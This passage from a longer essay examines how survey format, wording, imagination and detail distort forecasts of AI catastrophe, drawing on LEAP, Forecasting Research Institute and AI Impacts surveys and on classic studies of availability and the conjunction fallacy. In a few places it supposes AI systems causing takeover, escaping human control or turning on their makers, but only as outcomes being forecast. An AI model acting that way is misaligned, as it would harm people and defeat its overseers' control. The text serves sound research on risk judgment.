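| Constant risk, starting from 5% | 5% | 12% | 23% | 40% |
| Other forecasters | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |
| Constant risk, starting from 13% | 13% | 29% | 50% | 75% |

The two groups gave almost the same estimates for the longest time span, but only the specialists' estimates look consistent with a steady risk over time. The other group's estimates started much higher and then rose too slowly.

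Some of this gap may come from averaging. Suppose half of a group thinks there is no risk and the other half puts it at 26% over ten years, for an average of 13%. If everyone applied the constant-risk rule perfectly, the average for a hundred years would be 48%, not 75%, because the worried half's estimate cannot exceed 100% and the other half's stays at zero. A group that disagrees sharply can therefore look insensitive to time even if none of its members is. The same could be true of the ordinary forecasters in the Assad experiment if their figures are averages, though the disagreement would have to be extreme to produce a rise of only one point.

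The answer scale was also crude. Forecasters could choose only 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and were instructed to round anything below 5% down to zero. As a result, 65% of the judgments about weapons and borders were zero. A forecaster who believed that AI had a 3% chance of killing everyone would have had to answer 0%.

### What the rule can and cannot do for AI

Suppose someone gives AI catastrophe a 3% chance between 2026 and 2100, a period of 74 years. At constant risk, the chance in any one decade is:

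1 − (1 − 0.03)^(10/74) ≈ 0.4%

The same forecaster should then give about 1% for a catastrophe by 2050. A person who says 3% for the century without having thought about dates can check that estimate against the implied 0.4% a decade, which may seem surprisingly low or may fit what they believe.

Assuming a constant risk doesn't give the right answer for AI. Weak AI systems pose almost no risk, so the danger depends on when much more powerful ones arrive, and it could rise steeply from one decade to the next. It could later fall if people learn to control such systems, or if the first very powerful ones turn out to be safe.

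Uncertainty about the size of the risk also makes the forecast depart from a constant rate. Suppose someone is 90% sure that AI is harmless and gives a 10% chance to the view that it carries a 5% risk of catastrophe every year. Their estimate should be 4% for the first decade but only 2.4% for the second, even though nothing about the world changes between the two. The second figure is lower because, if the dangerous view were true, the catastrophe would quite likely have happened already.

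A longer period or a lower severity threshold can never make a catastrophe less likely. Recent forecasts by AI experts meet both constraints comfortably. They come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, other experts and the public, introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that an AI catastrophe would kill over a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median answers under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030.

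| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These answers clearly vary with the time span. In the slow scenario, they correspond to a risk of about 0.02% a year until the end of 2030, 0.05% a year from then until 2050, and 0.02% a year after that. In the rapid scenario, the risk is about 0.2% a year until 2050 and half that afterwards. Both patterns make sense if the experts think the danger depends on when powerful AI arrives and later eases. But the slowdown after 2050 would also appear if they had stuck too closely to their earlier figures, and the medians can't distinguish the two explanations.

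The answers also vary with severity. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, compared with 5% for the far larger catastrophe even in the rapid scenario. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report that in the 2022 tournament the median superforecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% and the chance of extinction at 0.0001%, a hundred times lower. Forecasters who see such questions side by side evidently adjust for severity, but it is harder to tell whether they adjust enough, because nobody knows how much less likely the worse event is.

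### Percentages and "1 in X"

The answer format causes the largest known distortion. To compare the tournament's participants with the public, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability, as a percentage, that humanity would be extinct by 2100. The median answer was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up with respondents from the same sample, the institute asked people to give the chance of extinction as "1 in X" instead. It first showed them ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The median answer was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

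The first figure is 750,000 times lower than 5%, and the second is 600,000 times lower than 2%. A 5% chance of extinction means 410 million expected deaths, while a chance of 1 in 15 million means about 550. That range is too wide for sensible planning.

Yet each set of answers looks reasonable by itself, so a coherence test within either survey would have missed the problem. In both, extinction caused by AI is less likely than extinction from any cause, as it must be, and AI makes up 40% of the total risk in one and 50% in the other. The graduates seem to have had a fairly stable idea of how AI compares with other dangers, but almost none of how large any of the dangers are.

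The institute changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so the experiment can't show which lowered the answers. People asked for a percentage may think in whole numbers from 1 to 99, which makes 1% or 2% a natural answer for "very unlikely". The examples may have mattered just as much, because they showed people what very small probabilities look like and went down to 1 in 10 million, close to the median answer. Earlier research on everyday hazards had found that seeing comparable risks makes people less likely to grossly overestimate rare events, but does not remove the effect of the answer scale.

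A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* suggested a way to separate the effect of the answer format from that of the example events. One group would see rare events written as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and answer in percentages. Another would see much more common events written as "1 in X", such as 1 in 6 for the roll of a die, and answer in that form. If the rare examples cause the low estimates, only the first group's answers should fall sharply.

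A risk feels larger to readers when it is written as "1 in 20" than as "5 in 100", although the two are equal. Pighin, Bogani and colleagues, in *The effect of the 1-in-X numerical format on choices*, tested whether this affects real decisions. Across several online experiments, they gave 1,039 people in Britain £1 each and had them choose between giving up a few pence for certain and taking a 5% chance of losing the whole pound. When the certain loss was 5 pence, the two options were worth the same on average, and fewer people took the gamble if they read its risk as "1 in 20". The same was true at 6 pence, but not at 7. One explanation that Pighin and colleagues discuss is that a single losing ticket is easier to imagine than five.

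This result could be consistent with the extinction experiment, even though estimates in the "1 in X" format were far lower there, because reading a probability and producing one are different tasks. If "1 in 1,000" feels more alarming than 0.1%, someone who wants to express a mild worry will choose a larger X and so report a lower probability. But an effect that disappears when the price changes by two pence can't account for much of a 750,000-fold difference.

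Some respondents may also have thought that a larger X meant a higher probability. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that people comparing 1 in 500 with 1 in 700 may think the second is more likely because 700 is the larger number. Someone who made that mistake about extinction would type a larger X to express more worry. Nobody has shown that this happened, but it would push the median in the direction the institute found.

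The examples may have corrected an exaggeration or created an underestimate, so these results don't show that either answer is right. Critics of AI risk can't cite 1 in 30 million as the public's true opinion, and their opponents can't cite 2%.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to experts. In the tournament, which used percentages, the median expert gave AI extinction by 2100 a 3% chance and the median superforecaster 0.38%. In the discussion of the announcement, an employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, speaking personally, said that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, because most experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that a smaller effect could still be large. If a change of format lowered experts' answers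 by a factor of 10,000 instead of 750,000, their median of 3% would become about 1 in 300,000.

The critic is right that expertise in AI is no protection in itself, but some indirect evidence supports the employee's view. LEAP's median expert answered 0.08% when asked for a percentage, and the median superforecaster answered 0.0001%, or 1 in a million. The format therefore can't have kept their answers above 1%, as it may have done with the graduates. They might still have gone lower after reading about lightning and presidents. No published experiment seems to have tested both formats on AI experts. In November 2025, a co-author of the LEAP report wrote that the panel's surveys include tests of framing, with results to follow.

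### Wording in surveys of AI researchers

There is better evidence that the wording of a question affects AI experts' answers. In 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey assigned questions at random, so the answers to different versions can be compared. About 95% of respondents answered one of three versions of a question about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

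| What causes extinction or disempowerment | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |

The first two versions differ only in their time span. Adding a limit of 100 years left the median unchanged and lowered the average by less than two points. This could be scope insensitivity, or researchers may believe that if AI is going to destroy humanity, it will do so well before 2123.

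The third version is harder to defend. Losing control of an AI system is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, since people could also deliberately use AI to kill everyone. Extinction from loss of control therefore can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, yet researchers gave it a higher probability. The medians exaggerate the difference, because people like round numbers and few choose anything between 5% and 10%, but the averages differ in the same direction. The words "inability to control" probably suggested a particular way for things to go wrong, which respondents to the general question had to think of for themselves.

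Changing the wording at most doubled the researchers' median estimate, whereas changing the format and examples shifted the college graduates' answers by a factor of hundreds of thousands. But all three versions of the researchers' survey asked for a percentage, so it did not test the effect of answer format. The survey shows that researchers' answers are fairly steady under modest changes of wording, but not how they would respond to a drastic change.

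Wording had a much larger effect on dates. The survey asked some researchers when unaided machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others when machines will be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and the combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116, 69 years later. An occupation seems to be just a set of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. Some people dispute that a job is only a set of tasks, but the questions were about what machines could do, not whether anyone would let them, which removes the most obvious reason for a long delay.

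The survey also asked about dates in two ways. Some researchers gave the year by which an event would have a certain probability, such as 50%. Others gave the probability that it would happen within a certain number of years. Both describe the same belief, so the answers should agree, but the second framing tends to produce later dates. People given a fixed period may treat it as a fresh question and forget how the probability should build up from one period to the next, which is the same mistake as in the Assad experiment. AI Impacts kept each respondent to one framing throughout to avoid confusion. The published dates combine answers from both framings, so they fall between the two.

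These shifts matter for estimates of catastrophe by a given date. If an AI researcher can place full automation in 2047 or 2116 depending on one noun in the question, a forecast of disaster by 2050 that relies on such a date is at least as unstable as the date.

### The 2025 dispute over LEAP

Respondents sometimes understand a question differently from the people who report the results. The survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, published in November 2025, described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. *Introducing LEAP* originally stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, although the survey had not asked for that probability.

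Yarrow Bouchard, a critic of the report, noticed the discrepancy, and the pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out why it matters. Imagine a panellist who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. This person thinks that the panel will recognise rapid progress 90% of the time if it happens, and will wrongly report it 20% of the time if it doesn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then:

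0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 36%

So a question about the probability of the panel's verdict would get a different answer from a question about progress. The actual question asked for something else, the share of panellists who would say "rapid". Someone who expects nearly all of them to say it in one future and few in another has no obvious single number to give, and the best answer depends on the scoring rule. In a similar example, titotal calculated that the best answer would be 35% under the rule LEAP used and 20% under another common rule.

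Few people would do this arithmetic in the middle of a long survey. The scenarios ran to more than three pages, with no reminder of the question at the end. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question. Some panellists probably gave their own probability of rapid progress and others predicted a vote, so the 23% mixes answers to different questions.

The institute corrected the wording of its report but defended the question, because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, whereas a vote can be counted and the forecasts scored. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, added that asking about the panel separates a stubborn person's own opinion from what that person expects others to conclude. He also argued, and titotal accepted, that the error had little effect on the report's main findings, which rested on several kinds of evidence.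 But a question that can be scored isn't much use for learning what experts believe if they don't understand it. Asking for the probability directly alongside questions that can be scored, as titotal proposed, would have met both needs.

Bouchard also objected that even the "slow" scenario assumed a lot of progress and that the survey offered no slower option. A co-author of the report, who was not speaking for the institute, replied that respondents were choosing the *best match*, so "slow" also covered anything slower. That is a fair reading of the instructions, but the labels "slow" and "rapid" may still suggest to respondents what pace is normal.

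The dispute was about AI progress, but it also affects how to read the panel's later forecasts of catastrophe. The experts' median estimate of the risk by 2100 was 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Combining those into one overall estimate requires knowing how likely the experts think each scenario is, which the 2025 question doesn't reliably measure.

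## How ease of recall and imagination changes judged likelihood

### Reading effort as evidence

The AI researchers who gave loss of control a higher probability than AI disasters in general may have found the narrower outcome easier to picture. The theory of availability explains how that could raise an estimate. According to Tversky and Kahneman, someone who wonders whether a couple will divorce can search their memory for similar couples or try to make up a plausible story that ends in divorce. The more easily the examples or story come to mind, the more likely they judge divorce to be.

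People seem to be good at judging how easily they can recall examples. Tversky and Kahneman gave 28 students seven seconds to estimate how many items they could name in two minutes from a category such as flowers or Russian novelists. Across 16 categories, these estimates correlated at 0.93 with the number of items students actually produced. So if availability misleads people, the error probably comes later, when they treat easy recall as a sign that something is common.

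The clearest demonstration of that error used recorded lists of 39 names. Each list had 19 very famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Listeners who tried to recall the names remembered an average of 12.3 of the very famous names and 8.4 of the less famous ones. Another 99 listeners judged whether their list had more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names. Everyone heard the whole list, so a biased sample can't explain the mistake. The psychologist Stuart McKelvie reported similar results with new lists in the 1990s.

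The experiment on the letter "r" is weaker evidence. It covered five consonants, and 105 of 152 people gave the wrong answer for most of them. But only eight consonants are more common in third place than at the start of a word, and Tversky and Kahneman picked all five from those eight. Someone who guessed that consonants usually come first would have been wrong about every letter in the experiment, despite being right about most consonants. When Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer tested a broader set of letters in 1998, they found that people's estimates roughly followed the real frequencies and didn't fit the predictions of availability.

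In the experiment with names, people recalled more of the names that were easier to recall, so they might have judged by how many they recalled rather than how easily. Norbert Schwarz and his colleagues separated the two in 1991 by asking students to describe either six or twelve occasions when they had been assertive. The students asked for twelve came up with more examples but found the task harder, and they rated themselves as less assertive than those asked for six.

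### Judging causes of death

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, examined whether availability affects judgments of real risks. They showed 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, pairs of causes of death and asked which killed more Americans and how many times more. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose strokes. On average, the students judged accidents to be 25 times as deadly as strokes.

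Another 74 students estimated how many Americans died each year from each of 41 causes. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told some that road accidents killed 50,000 people a year and told the rest that electrocution killed 1,000. The table gives some of the results. The averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of extreme answers.

| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate, given the road figure | Average estimate, given the electrocution figure |
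|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 64 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

The estimates varied far less than the actual death tolls. Heart disease killed 369,000 times as many people as botulism, but students given the figure for road deaths thought it killed about 68 times as many. They overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. Causes with similar death tolls also got very different estimates. Tornadoes and lightning were about equally deadly, yet the estimates for tornadoes were five to seven times higher. Diabetes killed twice as many people as homicide, but students thought it killed about a quarter as many.

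Lichtenstein and colleagues noticed that people gave relatively high estimates for sensational deaths and relatively low ones for "quiet killers". They went through 184 days of the local newspaper and found reports of 278 deaths from homicide, 29 from suicide and none from diabetes. Causes that the newspaper reported more often tended to get higher estimates than their real frequency would predict, with a correlation of nearly 0.6.

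This doesn't establish that vivid stories distort memory, because the students may have accurately remembered an unrepresentative sample of deaths. A reader who remembered and counted every death in the newspaper would conclude that homicide was almost ten times as common as suicide, when it was actually rarer. The students were also young and probably knew few people who had died of a stroke.

The researchers also gave one group of students the average answers from the earlier experiment, warned them that publicity, memorability and imaginability could distort their judgments, and asked for better answers. On average, 53.8% of the new answers came closer to the truth, compared with 52.4% in a group that had no warning. One would expect such a small difference if the students mainly lacked facts, because someone who learns that newspapers exaggerate homicide still doesn't know by how much.

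A further challenge came from Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*. They pointed out that researchers had generally used availability to explain errors after finding them, without deriving predictions from it and testing them. They therefore wrote down four precise accounts of how people might compare two risks, and tested them on causes of death, types of cancer and infectious diseases. Two accounts did best, and their performance was almost indistinguishable:

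- People count the cases they can recall among their family, friends and acquaintances.
- People have a roughly accurate sense of how common each risk is, but their uncertainty pulls every estimate towards the middle.

An account based on how often people come across the name of each risk in print did less well.

The pull towards the middle, or regression to the mean, can happen without vivid images. Someone who isn't sure how many people botulism kills may reasonably guess a number closer to the toll of a typical cause of death. That guess will be much too high for botulism, and the same habit will produce one that is much too low for heart disease, though it may reduce the person's total error across all the causes. Regression can explain why estimates vary too little, but not why tornadoes seemed so much deadlier than lightning, since uncertainty alone should affect two equally common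 causes in the same way.

### Imagining something that has not happened

When an event has no precedent, people have no past cases to count. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people construct scenarios instead, usually simple ones in which one or two obvious things change and everything else stays the same. They also suspected that one compelling scenario makes it harder to think of others, and that people in a conflict underestimate how much initiative the other side will take, which could be why a mediocre chess player discovers so many new possibilities after switching sides. They offered all of this as speculation to guide later research. They supported their claim that a film about accidental nuclear war makes such a war seem more likely for a while by appealing to what readers "must have noticed".

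*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) tested whether imagining an event is enough to make it seem more likely. Earlier studies had found that explaining how something might happen has this effect, but explaining gives people reasons as well as a picture. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning then thought a Carter win more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. This supports the idea that imagination alone can raise an estimate, although some students may have thought of reasons for the result while picturing it.

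If people judge how likely something is by how easily they can imagine it, trying and failing to imagine it should make it seem less likely. Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and their colleagues tested this in 1985 by telling students about an illness that was supposedly spreading on their campus. Some students were given symptoms that were easy to picture, such as muscle aches, headaches and a lack of energy. Others were given symptoms that were harder to picture, such as an inflamed liver and a vague sense of disorientation. Compared with students who only read about the same symptoms, those who imagined having the easy ones thought they were more likely to catch the illness, and those who tried to imagine the difficult ones thought they were less likely to catch it.

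The symptoms themselves can't explain why imagining them raised one estimate and lowered the other, because readers and imaginers had the same description. An illness that causes headaches might reasonably seem more common than one that inflames the liver, but that would be true whether or not anyone pictured it.

Few studies have tried to replicate these effects. In 1982, Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter reported that people who imagined being arrested or winning a contest thought it more likely to happen to them, which supports Carroll's result. There is less evidence that people give lower estimates for things that are hard to picture, although that finding matters more for events with no precedent. Neither Carroll's experiment nor the illness experiment appears to have had a large preregistered replication, like the one that failed to reproduce the effect of identifying a single sick child.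 Both experiments measured estimates soon after the exercise, so they don't show that a scenario imagined years ago still affects a person's judgment.

### Supplying examples through wording

A question can also help people imagine a rare event by making examples easier to find. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* reports two experiments in which mock jurors read about a murder suspect whose DNA matched the evidence and who claimed the match was a coincidence. It concludes that jurors gave this claim more weight when they could easily imagine other people who would also match. For example, a match probability of 1 in 1,000 sounds damning, but in a city of a million people it means about a thousand others would match, and a juror can picture some of them.

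In 2008, Ben Newell and his colleagues tested this idea against a simpler one, that people give more weight to any small chance written as a frequency, such as "20 out of 2,000", than to the same chance written as a percentage, such as "1%". They used welcome and unwelcome rare events, including lottery wins. Their results fitted the simpler idea better. People gave more weight to chances written as frequencies, while wording designed to bring examples to mind made little difference.

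Human extinction may be an exception even to the simpler idea. A reader can picture "20 out of 2,000 patients," but no one has seen anything like "20 out of 2,000 Earths." This might be one reason the "1 in X" format didn't raise the college graduates' estimates of extinction risk, though the examples shown with it are a more obvious reason.

### High estimates and incautious choices

People sometimes overestimate the chance of a rare event, yet act as though it were less likely than it is. Barron and Yechiam (2009), in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, found both errors in the same people. In their first experiment, 24 Israeli students repeatedly chose between two unmarked buttons. One always took away 3 points. The other had a 15% chance of taking away 20 points and otherwise took nothing, so the average loss was 3 points for both. The students had to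 learn this from experience. After 50 rounds, they also began to estimate the chance that the risky button would take away 20 points on the next round.

Their average estimate was 27%. If that were correct, choosing the risky button would lose them 5.4 points on average, so they should have avoided it. Yet they chose it 80% of the time.

Barron and Yechiam attribute the choices partly to small samples. People who are deciding what to do tend to rely on a few recent outcomes, and a few outcomes often contain no rare event. The chance that four rounds in a row pass without the 20-point loss is:

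0.85^4 ≈ 52%

Someone who remembers only the last four rounds will usually have seen no loss. The effect is stronger for rarer events. If each person independently faces a 1% chance of a disaster each year, about 74% of people will go thirty years without one.

The students' estimates of the chance of a loss averaged 18% straight after a loss and 28% after a round without one. This is the opposite of what the theory of availability predicts, since a loss that has just happened should be very easy to recall. The students seem to have thought that another loss was not yet due, even as they became more cautious in their choices.

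The same split appeared outside the laboratory. In the summer of 2002, after suicide bombers had struck Israel on 71 days out of 700, Barron and Yechiam questioned 85 students. One group said they were more cautious on the day after a fatal attack than after a day without one (averaging 3.56 against 2.58 on a 1-to-5 scale). The other group thought another attack was less likely on the day after a fatal one (2.21 against 3.52). Attacks had actually been more frequent on days after an attack (16% or 17%) than on days after a quiet one (9%), though this difference could be due to chance.

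*Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events* (Szollosi, Liang and colleagues, 2019) makes people look less contradictory. It reports three experiments that repeated the button task with 412 people in Australia. On average, participants again gave high estimates and preferred the risky button. But among those whose estimates the researchers analysed individually, 77% gave estimates that changed systematically with the number of rounds since the last loss. These people apparently believed they could predict when the next loss was coming.

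Their choices made sense given that belief. They pressed the risky button when they thought a loss was unlikely and the safe one when they thought a loss was due. Most rounds brought no loss, so they mostly took the risk. Their estimates also swung up and down, and because there is much more room above 15% than below it, the average was too high. Participants who earned money for accurate estimates overestimated less. When asked at the end how many losses they had seen, participants answered about 15 on average, while the true number was 18. They remembered the losses fairly well and, if anything, recalled too few, so the high estimates can't have come from remembering too many.

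That explanation doesn't apply to AI catastrophe, because there is no series of outcomes in which to look for patterns, but the point about small samples may apply. Everyone who uses AI has had many experiences of it without a catastrophe, and if people act on experience, this will encourage them to keep using it. But Barron and Yechiam also note that people tend to give rare results too much weight when they read the odds of a single gamble instead of learning them from repeated outcomes. Someone could therefore answer a survey about AI based on what they have read, while relying on their own experience for daily decisions.

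That might help explain why Americans gave human extinction a fairly high probability but a low priority, though no one seems to have tested this.

### The tragedy of the uncommons

In 2016, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener argued that the lack of past cases leads whole societies to neglect the worst risks. He called this the "tragedy of the uncommons", after the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource, such as a fishery, because each gains by taking more. Overfishing happens often enough for societies to learn from it and make rules. They may not get that chance with a catastrophe that has never happened before and might destroy them the first time it does.

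Wiener gave three main reasons for the neglect:

- People have no recent example to remember, so the risk doesn't alarm them.
- Very large numbers of deaths leave them numb.
- The threat of punishment or lawsuits deters few people from causing a disaster that might leave no courts to try them.

He thought this reversed the usual difference between experts and the public. The public often worries more than experts about risks that have been in the news, but he expected experts to worry more about catastrophes without precedent. He also argued that being unable to learn from experience is a better reason for precaution than uncertainty is.

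The argument about memory is plausible, and the flood managers who could not imagine a flood larger than any they had seen are a good parallel. But people can also fear something that has never happened. When biologists learned to combine DNA from different species in the 1970s, much of the public debate was about dangerous organisms that nobody had made, and the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity. A good story can therefore cause alarm even when there is no precedent to remember. Neglect alone also does not show that availability is responsible, since Wiener's point about deterrence would hold even if everyone judged the probability correctly.

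Forecasts of extinction from AI don't clearly support his prediction about experts either. When all three groups answered in percentages, the median expert in the 2022 tournament gave a figure only slightly higher than the median college graduate's, and the median superforecaster gave a lower one. So whether experts were more worried than the public depends on which group is counted as experts.

### Opposite predictions for AI catastrophe

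If events that are easier to imagine seem more likely, people should overestimate the likelihood of AI disasters that fiction has helped them picture. Their estimates should be highest for the kinds of disaster that suit films best.

The same theory predicts that people will underestimate the likelihood of a disaster when they can't imagine the steps leading to it. An AI catastrophe might take many steps, involve systems that don't yet exist, and depend on the moves of an AI that plans better than the person imagining it. People also tend to underestimate how much initiative an opponent will take. Someone might try for five minutes to work out how software could kill everyone, give up, and conclude that it couldn't. Their failure is weak evidence for that conclusion, just as a novice's failure to see how a grandmaster will win is weak evidence that the grandmaster won't. The evidence would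 be stronger if many capable people had searched for years and found nothing.

Regression to the mean is a rival explanation for overestimates. If the true probability of an AI catastrophe is tiny, uncertainty alone could make people overestimate it, even if they have never seen a film about AI.

An experiment could separate these explanations by varying how easily people imagine a catastrophe while giving them all the same information. Everyone would read descriptions of a robot uprising and of a less familiar route to disaster. Some would then immediately estimate the probability of extinction. Others would first try to picture one of the two events in detail and rate how hard this was. If ease matters, picturing the uprising should raise estimates, and struggling to picture the unfamiliar route should lower them, as trying to imagine the difficult symptoms did in 1985. If regression alone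 is the explanation, estimates should not change in either case.

This would not rule out the possibility that people who picture an event think of new reasons to expect it. Schwarz's method could test for this by asking some participants to think of two ways AI might cause extinction and others to think of ten. Thinking of ten produces more reasons but is much harder. Estimates should therefore be higher after ten if people judge by the number of reasons, and lower if they judge by how easily the reasons come to mind. Participants would have to think of the ways themselves, because a ready-made list would give them the reasons without the effort.

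## Detailed scenarios, chains of steps and causes left off the list

A forecaster who reads someone else's account of a catastrophe doesn't have to imagine it, but the description can still change how likely it seems. Adding detail to a scenario can't make it more probable, because each detail is one more thing that has to come true. A flood caused by an earthquake, for example, can't be more probable than a flood from any cause. The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging a combination of events more probable than one of those events.

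### The invasion of Poland

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The geometric means of their estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, so the forecasters gave the more specific event more than three times the probability.

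Those figures can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which is wrong. Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. The people who estimated 0.14% may not have thought of Poland, which was then under martial law. If so, the mention of an invasion gave the others a good reason to expect a break in relations, and the lower figure resulted from a failure of imagination. Tversky and Kahneman thought the story had misled people. In their view, people naturally ask how likely a break would be *if* there were an invasion, and the high answer raises their estimate of both events happening.

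The answers to a question about oil fit both accounts. Forecasters put the probability of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and the probability of the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%. The gap is smaller than for Poland, and Tversky and Kahneman suggest this is because anyone who imagines such a fall will think of high prices without being prompted.

A failure of imagination can't explain the errors people make when they see both descriptions side by side. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Fifty-eight percent chose the second. When the researchers asked another group a version in which the man over 55 was a different man from the survey, only 29% made the mistake. A man's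 age helps to explain his own heart attack but not someone else's, so the errors seem to come largely from the causal link between age and heart attacks.

People also make the mistake in bets, where the word "probability" doesn't appear. Tversky and Kahneman described a die with four green faces and two red ones. Of 59 people, 63% said they would rather bet on red-green-red-red-red-green than on red-green-red-red-red. The longer sequence can't come up without the shorter one, but the extra green makes it look more typical of a mostly green die. In a similar problem, 76% of people picked the correct argument when the researchers wrote it out for them.

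The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that many such errors disappear when people are asked about frequencies. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, reviews the dispute over the conjunction fallacy, overconfidence and the neglect of base rates. Asking how many men out of a hundred are over 55 and have had heart attacks may help people see that this group is a subset of the men who have had heart attacks. It is less clear how to ask about a single event, such as an invasion of Poland in 1983, in terms of frequencies.

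The AI Impacts survey found the same pattern as in Istanbul when its question specified a loss of control over AI. Either a persuasive story or a failure of imagination could again explain it.

Tversky and Kahneman found that adding a motive can make an act seem more likely. Students read about a secretive businessman under police investigation. In one group, half ranked "killed one of his employees to prevent him from talking to the police" as more likely than drug addiction. In another group, which saw only "killed one of his employees", 23% ranked it as more likely than drug addiction. In similar problems, a motive tended to raise the estimate when it explained the act well, seemed fairly likely in itself and wouldn't have occurred to people unprompted. An unfamiliar reason for an AI to turn on its makers could easily meet all three conditions, whether or not it is true.

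### What people forget when a cause is missing

Amos Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). On their account, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, s, which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. If exactly one of A and B must be true, the judged probability of A is:

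P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, give the rule for what happens when a researcher unpacks a description, meaning that a list of particular cases replaces a general term. If homicide, H, consists of homicide by an acquaintance, Ha, and homicide by a stranger, Hs, then:

s(H) ≤ s(Ha or Hs) ≤ s(Ha) + s(Hs)

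So a list should have at least as much support as the general term, and judging each item separately should give the highest total.

Suppose someone's support for an AI catastrophe this century is 1 and their support for no catastrophe is 19. They will put the probability at 1/20, or 5%. If a list of particular catastrophes doubles their support for catastrophe, their answer for the same event rises to 2/21, or 9.5%. If a list of ways to avoid catastrophe doubles their support for no catastrophe instead, their answer falls to 1/39, or 2.6%.

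Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found that doctors gave a set of possible diagnoses a higher total probability when more of them were named. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 doctors at Stanford. Some gave probabilities for two named diagnoses and "none of the above", while others were given a longer list that named three more diagnoses. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. Those with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above", which together cover the same possibilities, an average total of 69%. The average for gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, was 31% on the short one and 16% on the long one.

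The researchers also described a man who had just had a heart attack to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the average estimates added up to 164%. With only two possibilities, the total was 99%: one group of medical students gave the man a 78% chance of surviving his stay in hospital, and another gave him a 21% chance of dying there. So people exaggerate a specific possibility when its alternatives are a vague group, rather than automatically exaggerating whatever a question asks about.

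The same thing could happen to a forecaster who estimates the probabilities of several routes to AI catastrophe separately and adds them up. Koehler and colleagues found that such totals also grow when the evidence fits every possibility. They told 115 people that a student was majoring in one of four social sciences and had taken a particular course. The estimated probabilities of the four majors added up to more when the course was relevant to all of them, such as statistics, than when it was a course like physics. News of a much more capable AI might have a similar effect, because it would make takeover, war and engineered disease all seem more plausible. A forecaster who considered each alone might raise every estimate by too much.

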